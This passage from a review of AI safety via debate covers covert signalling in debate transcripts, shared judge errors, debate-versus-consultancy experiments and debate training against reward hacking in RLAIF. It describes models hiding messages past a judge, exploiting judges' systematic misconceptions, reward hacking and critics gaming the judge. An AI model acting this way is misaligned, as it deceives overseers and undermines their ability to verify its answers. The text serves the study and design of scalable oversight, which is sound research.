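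The information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps. When K is 1, the shifts must be smaller than 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T approaches 1 only after nearly 6 million steps. The theorem assumes that the probability of a yes is between 1% and 99% at every step, and it doesn't specify the constant that multiplies Δ²T.

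Holland and colleagues' partial remedy lets the opponent object to a consistent drift over the last W steps. A model that shifts its estimates by at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most once in 150 debates, while an honest model with a true claim wins at least three times in five. W must exceed 256 to catch shifts that the ordinary check misses, and a larger W means more work for the judge. The remedy limits only this kind of signal, so the model could still convey a message through its choice among equally accurate arguments.

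None of this makes the verdict wrong, and the proof doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way. This behavior matters most when people reuse the transcript for other purposes, such as deciding whom to blame for the state of the bridge.

### Mistakes the judges share

All these protocols take people's final judgments as correct by definition. If a person misjudges the one step that the opponent points to, the rest of the protocol can't correct the mistake. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

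The forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes a debate protocol's guarantee from a further claim its users need. The guarantee concerns what an agreed procedure would output if it could consult people. The further claim is that this output is safe even when people's answers contain errors. Repeated sampling can correct for random errors, but not for systematic ones, where most people make the same mistake.

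A jury is an obvious remedy with the same limit. Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of judging the disputed step correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time. If the step exploits a common misconception and each juror has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A dishonest model that knows which steps people tend to misjudge can try to build its argument around them.

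More typically, jurors share some mistakes but not others. Suppose a common misconception misleads every juror on 20% of questions, and each juror is right 75% of the time on the rest. A single juror is then right 60% of the time, and a jury's accuracy approaches 80% as it grows but can't exceed it. AI judges have the same problem, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding copies of the same model to a jury barely improved its accuracy.

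Members of a more varied jury would share fewer mistakes. Developers can also change the procedure, and the forum post lists some of the choices, including whether to use counterarguments, when to consult people and how to train the judges. The theorems about debate don't establish whether a given choice corrects a particular bias, because that depends on people.

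## Debate in experiments: when a weaker judge does better

The theory of debate assumes that a judge recognises a flaw once an opponent points it out. Researchers test this by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting the judges' mistakes. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model or person argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In the standard version, a coin toss decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always sides with the consultant will be correct about half the time.

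The results depend a great deal on what the judge lacks. In some experiments she can't read a text that the debaters can. In others she sees everything they see but is less capable or knows less about the subject.

### Judges who cannot read the text

The first clear success for debate came from an experiment with people in every role. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and a hard question about it with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the answers but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between language models, with both people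 and models as judges.

| Who argued | Who judged | Judge alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

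Guessing gives 50%, and model judges that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate closed more than half the gap between model judges' scores with no help and their scores with the story.

The exception is the second row, where GPT-4 did the arguing. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and in debates about a third of what it quoted had already been quoted. It was also worse at defending wrong answers, fooling the judge 13% of the time as a consultant, compared with 40% for human consultants. Consultancy did well with GPT-4 largely because GPT-4 rarely convinced the judge of a wrong answer.

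Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she prolonged the session. A judge who immediately declared the two answers equally likely would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three settings ranged from −1.16 to −1.24, so those judges would have scored better on average by immediately declaring the answers equally likely. Part of the loss comes from the penalty for extra rounds and the rest from overconfidence, since a judge who gives 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3.

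Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. For each argument, a model wrote up to 16 versions, and a second model that could not see the story picked the most convincing. Neither model was told which answer was right. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, and the judge's accuracy rose, whereas consultants improved more at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. A consultant has no opponent to quote the passage that undercuts a misleading quotation, so the judge has to guess that the passage exists and ask for it. When human judges went wrong in consultancy, it was usually because they had failed to get the key quotation from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

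Letting the judge question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy, but the judge's confidence was informative. When human judges discarded every verdict they held with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right.

All of this depends on the quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out. In economists' terms, this was verifiable disclosure, and each debater had a rival who gained by producing whatever it left out. Khan and colleagues also warn that debates between deceptive models might go differently, because their own models had training that favours honesty.

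### Judges who see everything

A genuine quotation from a hidden story gives the judge information that only the debaters have, whereas a debate about a mathematics problem can only save her effort. Hidden-text experiments therefore mainly test whether debaters bring out the evidence, and are a weaker test of whether a judge can follow an argument that is beyond her.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, using weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Later researchers describe the gains as smaller or absent in these settings. *Debate Helps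 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage also shrinks in the story experiments when judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

On very hard questions, debate can leave the judge no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues tested debate and their collaborative alternative on expert-level science questions, with judges weaker than the advisers. The two advisers start with different answers, one of them right, so guessing would score 50%. Judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, so they apparently learned nothing from it, and 62.1% of the time when the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement. Collaboration did better partly because the advisers settled the question before the judge had to, and that part of the gain reflects the advisers' accuracy more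 than the judge's.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports the most useful experiments for working out when a judge who sees everything benefits from hearing an opponent. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In consultancy, the judge then accepted or rejected the solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model first acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

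Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of her F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers she accepts. The F1 score for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers she rejects. A judge who accepts everything from a model that is right 70% of the time has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because she never catches a wrong answer.

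| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone: solver, judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
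| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Debate gave large gains on the first three pairs, and the changes on the last two could easily be chance. Most of the improvement on the three successful pairs came from wrong answers, where the F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for right answers. A consultant's one-sided argument made judges more likely to accept whatever answer it defended. The critic gave them a specific reason to reject an answer, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it tended to reject too many right answers when it saw only the answer, so its most common change was to accept more of them.

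Judges' ability to solve the problems did not predict which of them would gain, as the table shows. The critic's generator–verifier gap did not predict it either. Every stronger model was better at checking answers (76–91% right) than at finding them (60–74%), including the two that gave their judges no help.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions, both necessary. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was within one point of the judge or slightly worse, so it had nothing to teach the judge. Second, the judge has to treat an objection as a claim to check. If the critic says a program fails on an empty list, a judge who checks will trace what the program does with one. The unsuccessful judges tended to report that the solver said one thing and the critic another,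 and then pick a side. They checked less on their own with a critic than without one.

This pattern fits the idea that evidence is no more use than unsupported claims to a judge who can't or won't check it, but five pairs are a small sample. Even if the difference between critic and judge had nothing to do with the benefit, the three successful pairs would rank above the other two on that difference one time in ten. Both conditions also held on three pairs and failed on the other two, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their diagnosis a well-supported hypothesis within their own set of models, and say they cannot cleanly separate it from general differences in ability, partly because the puzzles were much harder than the code. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the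 gain on the first pair fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy.

Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which each side answers the other, the judge's macro-F1 did not measurably change, and the judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of questions. On the one successful pair where they tried it, adding a second consultant for the same solution did not help as much as adding a critic. So a developer who only wants a verdict on each answer does not need a full debate.

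On the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so the developer could have used the critic's verdicts without the judge and gotten about the same result. The judge is useful only if the critic might mislead it, and the critic had no incentive to do so in these experiments because nobody trained it on the judge's decisions. The experiments didn't test whether a judge that checks the critic's claims could also catch a dishonest critic, or whether the results transfer to research proposals or long-term plans, where a critic can't supply a failing input.

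Elasky and colleagues also put the transcripts to an unplanned use, building a corrected version of a different set of programming problems after objections in the transcripts revealed mismatches between the problem descriptions and the tests meant to define a correct answer.

### Judges who know little and believe something false

Judges usually have some opinion before they hear an argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, each pairing a true statement with a false one. About half of their participants started with a false general belief about their subject. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s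 dealt only with exploratory research and did not restrict an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Participants made 507 judgments across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 41.3% chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% after it. Accuracy among those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be chance.

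The before-and-after gain in the main experiment is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about debate than it sounds. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would make the gain a net 15 right answers. The group began well below 50% accuracy and ended at 57.6%, which 92 people are too few to distinguish reliably from chance. It also ended only about nine points above the consultancy group, which had started ten points higher, and the final gap could also be due to chance. The result is better evidence that debate can undo a false belief than that a person who has read a debate will be right.

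Some of the gain is hard to explain in theory. The debates contained no verified quotations, and participants had no other way to check the models' claims. The arguments were therefore close to cheap talk, from which an ideal judge learns nothing if both debaters care only about winning. The models' training favours truthfulness, so they probably argued less well for statements they could tell were false.

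Voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Accuracy stayed at about 62–63% when people discussed the debate afterwards in groups of two to four.

Language models had mixed results as judges of the same debates. The table shows their accuracy when they started without an assigned belief.

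| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Yes, narrowly |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | No |

Most of these models already had the right answers, so they had far less to gain than the people did, and the contrast in the paper's title is less sharp than it looks. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but barely changed that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. A model instructed to hold a belief may also respond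 to arguments differently from a person who does hold it.

Groups of identical models did badly when they had to reach a consensus. Discussion lowered the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often gave up their answers, and they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Mixing different models reversed that pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed groups of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%.

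### When people expect the model to be right

A judge who knows that a model is usually right has a further reason to stop checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI system was usually but not always correct. The system, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the questions were too specialised for most participants to answer alone. Everyone could talk with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. Those who had read both sides did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people checked long answers by searching online, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

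These results conflict with an earlier, more hopeful one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and suggest that part of the gain may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. On the factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

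A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can do better than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on any question. Together they are right on 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%. When the model's accuracy reaches 95%, the same rule gives 97%, only two points more than the model alone. The gain disappears as models learn what people already know, and the rule doesn't help a judge notice a mistake on a question she can't answer herself. Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare any method of oversight with plain deference to the model.

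### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a deliberately bad case of training on human approval. The consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which shows how much damage a model that only sounds truthful could do and gives debate and consultancy the same starting odds of 50%.

The coin toss is unrealistic, because no developer would deploy a model that argued for wrong answers half the time. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies between people, judges rejected 60% of wrong answers, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of right ones. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge with the same skill would score 90% × 88% + 10% × 60% = 85%, slightly above debate's 84%. The judge's score would rise only because the consultant defended fewer wrong answers.

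Debate looks weaker in this setting too. If a debate finds the right answer 84% of the time whichever answer the model prefers, and the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who follows the debate's verdict lowers her accuracy from 90% to 84%. The debate rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, a ratio of 5.25, but the ratio must exceed 9 for overriding the model to improve accuracy. Debate can still be worth running if the judge can refuse to act. With the payoffs from earlier examples, the required ratio falls to 4.5, and following the debate earns 0.72 per answer, against 0.70 for accepting everything.

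Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed the version in which the model picks its own side. The developer asks an untrusted model to choose an answer and justify it, shows both to a judge, asks her how likely the answer is to be right, and trains the model on her estimate. Roger argues that this can work even if the model is secretly pursuing other aims, as long as the developer trains it to be as convincing as possible. Such a model should choose whichever answer it can best defend, regardless of its other aims, so it should choose true answers if they are easier to make convincing.

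Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 story experiments, doubted the last step. He replied that a non-expert finds many arguments plausible on their own, and that he could write her a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. In a debate, he argued, she has to choose between the two, and comparing them helps her judge. His team's results are consistent with this, since selecting for persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. But his team assigned the sides and only picked the best of 16 drafts, so the experiment didn't test a model that learns over many rounds which side to take.

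Researchers have since used the name "consultancy" for a baseline that is easier to beat. Kenton and colleagues (2024), Elasky and colleagues, and Recchia and colleagues all let the model choose its answer but don't train it to persuade the judge. Recchia and colleagues note that both they and Kenton and colleagues found even this version hard to beat reliably. It is a fair test of whether a critic adds anything to what a current model would say anyway, and Elasky and colleagues' gains are more convincing because they hold up against it. It can't show how a method would fare against a model that has learned to persuade the judge.

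Another comparison, double consultancy, gives the judge separate arguments for both answers, with no replies. Recchia and colleagues report that it was the strongest alternative to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. It also bears on Khan's objection, because the judge can compare the two cases without any exchange between the debaters. If it does as well as debate, the benefit comes from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found the same when they removed the rebuttals from their debates.

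### Debate as a training signal

A developer who wants debate for safety would use its verdicts to train the model, and a judge's weaknesses do the most harm during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later tested this use of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means that the model learns to raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

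They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems alone and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a critic wrote an objection before the vote, and its reward was 1 minus the solver's share of the votes. The same model played both solver and critic, and the answer key was used only to measure the results.

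The baseline model's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| AI judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
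| Answer key supplies the reward | 77.3% |

The two-point gain recovers about 45% of what the developer loses by having no answer key. Keeping the accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and would go on training. This baseline is also closer to Roger's proposal than the earlier baselines, since the model chooses its answer and learns to make it convincing. Against this tougher baseline, the critic helped mainly by stopping the decline in accuracy.

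Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, short of the accuracy reached with the answer key. Tests of earlier versions against later ones suggest that both solver and critic had mostly stopped improving by then. Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

The debaters still learned to exploit the judge. In early trials the critic soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong, and training became useful only after the team limited the length of the critic's objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to exploitation of the judge by default unless there is some restriction like this. However, a short objection may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic learned to object to almost everything, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues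 also describe a separate study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy on easier problems while exploitation of the judge got worse.

Incentives also overrode the solver's instructions. When it was instructed to give wrong answers, training with a critic brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one instructed to deceive in its prompt.

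They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, held up better with a critique, and held up best when the solver could answer the critique. The solver's answer made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals hardly matter may therefore hold only when the judge is strong enough to check the first objection without help, or when no model is being trained against the judge.

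Math problems with a final answer are in some ways an awkward test of debate. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Even after a critic exposes the flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem herself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

In a final experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the answer key. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was its task, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, which sometimes meant defending a correct solution. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn much.
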